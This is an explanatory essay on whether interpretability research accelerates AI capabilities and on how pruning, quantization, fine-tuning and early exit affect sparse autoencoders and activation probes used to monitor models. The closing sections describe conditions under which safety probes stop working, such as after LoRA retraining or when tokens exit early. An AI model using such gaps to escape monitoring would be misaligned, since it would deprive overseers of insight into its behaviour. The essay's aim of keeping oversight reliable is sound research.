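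*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) asks whether findings could raise capabilities faster than they help alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It describes three routes:

- A result may itself be an improvement, if a change that makes a network easier to understand also makes it more capable. The post knows of no such case.
- A finding may motivate work on capabilities. Two papers had cited research on induction heads, described below, as a core motivation.
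- A tool may speed up ordinary development, for instance by showing whether fine-tuning has taught a model a certain concept.

The post's main criterion for publishing a result is how much it helps alignment compared with capabilities. Foundational insights carry the most risk because they can change architectures and training. Detection methods such as probes carry less, and another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little. The post recommends sharing risky work with a few trusted people first. It urges caution because nobody can take back a published idea, and because a few findings have most of the impact, so several harmless publications are weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

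The discovery of retrieval heads would have looked fairly safe by these criteria, since it only identified what some heads in existing models do. But within the same year, DuoAttention used the idea to shrink the KV cache, an application Wu and colleagues had recommended. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by Sharkey and colleagues, lists better inference and training among the field's aims.

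### Replies to the worry

*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* argues that a better interpretability tool helps alignment immediately, because people can act on what they see, for example by turning off a dangerous model. Using the same information to improve a model takes further work. The post also argues that interpretability is roughly necessary for alignment but not for capabilities. A developer can try a change and see whether the score goes up, but a good score doesn't show that the model has learned the right concept. The post acknowledges exceptions, such as findings that let people improve a model without knowing why it improved.

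Another reply is that interpretability has hardly advanced capabilities so far. But it has hardly advanced alignment either. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, the researcher Neel Nanda attributes both to the field not being very good yet, and expects its usefulness for both to grow together. If so, its small effect on capabilities so far is little evidence of what its effect would be if the field succeeded.

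Secrecy also has drawbacks that are easy to underestimate. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* compares interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which improved because thousands of people used and modified them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

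The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues for more spending on interpretability because of its practical benefits. It says that better understanding could help developers correct outdated facts, erase memorized secrets and block jailbreaks, and would make government agencies more willing to use AI in high-stakes work. The memo recommends research funding, joint projects with AI companies and a preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing. It does not list cheaper models as a benefit. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might still see faster adoption as a drawback.

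### The H3 architecture

The most cited example of interpretability helping capabilities is H3, or Hungry Hungry Hippos, a language model design from December 2022. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 instead uses a state space model, which carries a running summary from token to token, so its computation grows much more slowly with length.

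The borrowed idea concerns recall. In the sequence "a 3 b 7 c 1 a", the next token should be 3, because 3 followed the first "a". Transformers can do this with a pair of heads in different layers:

1. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector at 3 records that it came after "a".
2. At the second "a", the later head, called an induction head, looks for a token that came after an "a". It finds the 3 and copies it.

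Researchers at Anthropic had studied this mechanism. The H3 paper sketches a two-layer attention model that solves such recall tasks and names the Anthropic work as its inspiration. The Hyena paper, which presents a design that builds on H3, also credits research on how transformers work internally.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* described H3 as unlikely to become the state of the art, but took it as evidence that understanding models can lead to capability advances. In reply, a co-author of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with earlier advances, but that none he knew of had lasted as models grew.

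This reply looks weaker now than when he wrote it. Most large language models still use attention, but Nvidia's Nemotron hybrids use Mamba, a later state space model, in many of their layers. Even so, it is hard to establish how much these models owe to interpretability. State space models for language grew out of separate research on how a network can store a long signal in a small memory, which also gave H3 its name. The work on induction heads suggested what a replacement for attention had to do, but a team that tested state space models on recall might have reached the same conclusion without it.

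### Would measurement alone have found the method?

Pruning and early exit mostly don't require interpretability. Nvidia needed only test scores to choose which layers to remove from Llama 3.1, and CALM can use just the gap between the two highest output probabilities to determine when to exit.

DuoAttention supports the worry most strongly, because the finding about retrieval heads helped inspire it. But Ada-KV divides the cache using attention scores alone, so researchers would probably have developed a similar method just by measuring attention, perhaps later and in another form. The finding may have saved them some time, though nobody has measured how much.

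A more recent case uses the features that sparse autoencoders find. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, found that pruning disturbed these features most in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. They suspected that the damage came from earlier layers, so they removed only 20% of the weights from the earliest layers, raised the share steadily to 60% by the middle layers and kept it at 60% after that. With half the weights removed on average, this lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT.

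These are large gains, but finding the schedule probably didn't require an autoencoder. OWL, an earlier method, also removes different shares from different layers, based on how many outliers each layer has. Gupte and colleagues did not compare their schedule with OWL's, and they call their result preliminary. A simpler reason to spare the early layers is that any change there passes through all the layers above.

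However, pruning is unusually well suited to trial and error. Su and colleagues could test about 53,000 pruned models, but nobody can train that many large models to compare architectures. Another commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* reports the argument that tinkering will become too expensive as models grow, and that researchers may then turn to interpretability for ideas. The record of pruning provides little evidence against that argument.

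### Cheaper models and more capable models

The worry that interpretability speeds up AI is mainly about better architectures and training methods, which can produce a model that does something no earlier model could. Pruning, smaller caches and early exit are meant to keep what a model can already do while using less hardware.

Lower costs probably help almost everyone who runs a model, including companies with many users, safety researchers with small budgets and people who misuse open models, while new capabilities probably first help the few developers who can afford to train the largest models. This is a guess based on who pays for what, since none of the posts in this debate includes measurements.

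Lower memory use can still give a particular user a new capability. Llama-3-8B needs about 153 GB of memory to process a million tokens, including its weights and full cache. Converting half its key-value heads to streaming heads reduces this to about 85 GB, so a user with a 100 GB machine can process the text only after the change.

Developers can also use the compute they save for longer reasoning, more attempts per problem or more reinforcement learning, which requires models to generate huge amounts of text. Removing layers is a poor way to free up compute for this, since pruned reasoning models gain less from longer thinking. Quantization, smaller caches and having the full model check drafts preserve much more of what a model can do, so they are more likely to speed up AI development. Of these methods, only some of the cache methods draw much on knowledge of what individual heads do.

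### Sparse autoencoders on pruned models

Compression can also affect safety by making a model harder to oversee. For example, a developer may have trained autoencoders on the original model and then released a pruned version, whose activation vectors are slightly different.

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with the pruning method Wanda. They compared autoencoders trained on the original model with new ones trained on the pruned model. The table shows how much of the variance in the pruned model's layer 12 vectors each could reconstruct, where 1 is perfect.

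| Vectors | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.859 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.631 | 0.750 |
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.883 |

The original autoencoder did almost as well on the residual stream and clearly worse on the feed-forward output. The feed-forward comparison may be unreliable, because the paper gives the pruned model's own loss as 5.06 in one column and 3.13 in the other, and that loss should not depend on the autoencoder.

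Reconstruction is also a weak test, because researchers mainly want to use features to find and change what a model does. The 2026 study therefore tested interventions as well. In one, the researchers switch off the features behind a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, and measure how much of it disappears. In the other, they switch off the features for one concept and check that other concepts stay intact. The averages over all layers of Gemma-2-2B, with half the weights removed, were:

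| Pruning method | Variance reconstructed | Removing an association | Affecting only one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.0450 |
| Smallest weights first | 0.793 | 0.182 | 0.0131 |
| Wanda | 0.863 | 0.250 | 0.0330 |
| SparseGPT | 0.847 | 0.230 | 0.0325 |

With Wanda, reconstruction fell by only 2%, but the two intervention scores fell by 12% and 27%. Gupte and colleagues write that Wanda and SparseGPT stay within 15 to 25% of the original on these tests, but their own averages are slightly worse than that.

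They also derive a limit on the damage. Let E be the autoencoder's average squared error before pruning and E′ the error afterward. Let ε² be the average squared change that pruning causes in the vectors, and L the most by which the autoencoder can magnify a change in its input. Their result then simplifies to

√E′ ≤ √E + (1 + L) · ε

Removing the smallest weights did worst because it doesn't use the inputs. SparseGPT controls ε² more closely than Wanda does, so ε² doesn't explain why Wanda did slightly better here. The limit also applies only to reconstruction.

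*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) unintentionally provides the clearest warning that an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct the vectors of a model that no longer works. Google's autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model and only 2.4% after Wanda had removed half the weights. The paper concludes that people who prune with Wanda can keep using their existing autoencoders, but pruning had raised the model's perplexity from 64.2 to 34,020.

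Borobia and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the original and pruned models and matched their features. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest features had a match, but only 15% of the most common ones did. They think pruning spares specialized features. But both autoencoders apparently started from the same random values, and a rarely active feature changes little in training, so it could also match because it stayed near its starting point. In any case, the best-matched features affected the model's output no more than the worst-matched ones.

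*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) likewise checks features separately from perplexity. It compares each feature's activity on the same tokens before and after quantization.

These pruning studies all removed scattered weights. They don't show what happens to autoencoders when whole heads or layers are gone.

### Monitors after retraining and early exit

Developers also use probes, small classifiers that read a model's vectors and flag problems such as harmful requests. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, then changed the models but not the probes. Duan counted a probe as unusable if its chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one fell below 70%.

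Quantization made none of 840 probes unusable, but fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA made 13.75% of them unusable. Losses of at least five percentage points affected 1.9% of probes after quantization, about 43% after LoRA and 54% after QLoRA. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast between quantization and training a model to refuse harmful requests.

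Neither study tested pruning, but Gromov and colleagues repaired their shortened models with QLoRA, so recovery training may disable probes even when removing layers does not. This damage may be easy to fix, since Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes in a smaller set of tests by using unlabeled texts to learn a map from the new vectors back to the old ones. The method pairs each layer with the same layer before the update, so after removing layers, engineers would first have to decide which remaining layers correspond to which original ones.

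Early exit poses a more basic problem. When a token exits at layer 16, a probe at layer 24 has either no vector to read or, if the system fills its cache as CALM does, only a copy of the layer-16 vector. LayerSkip's drafting method avoids this problem because every token in the final text passes through all the layers.
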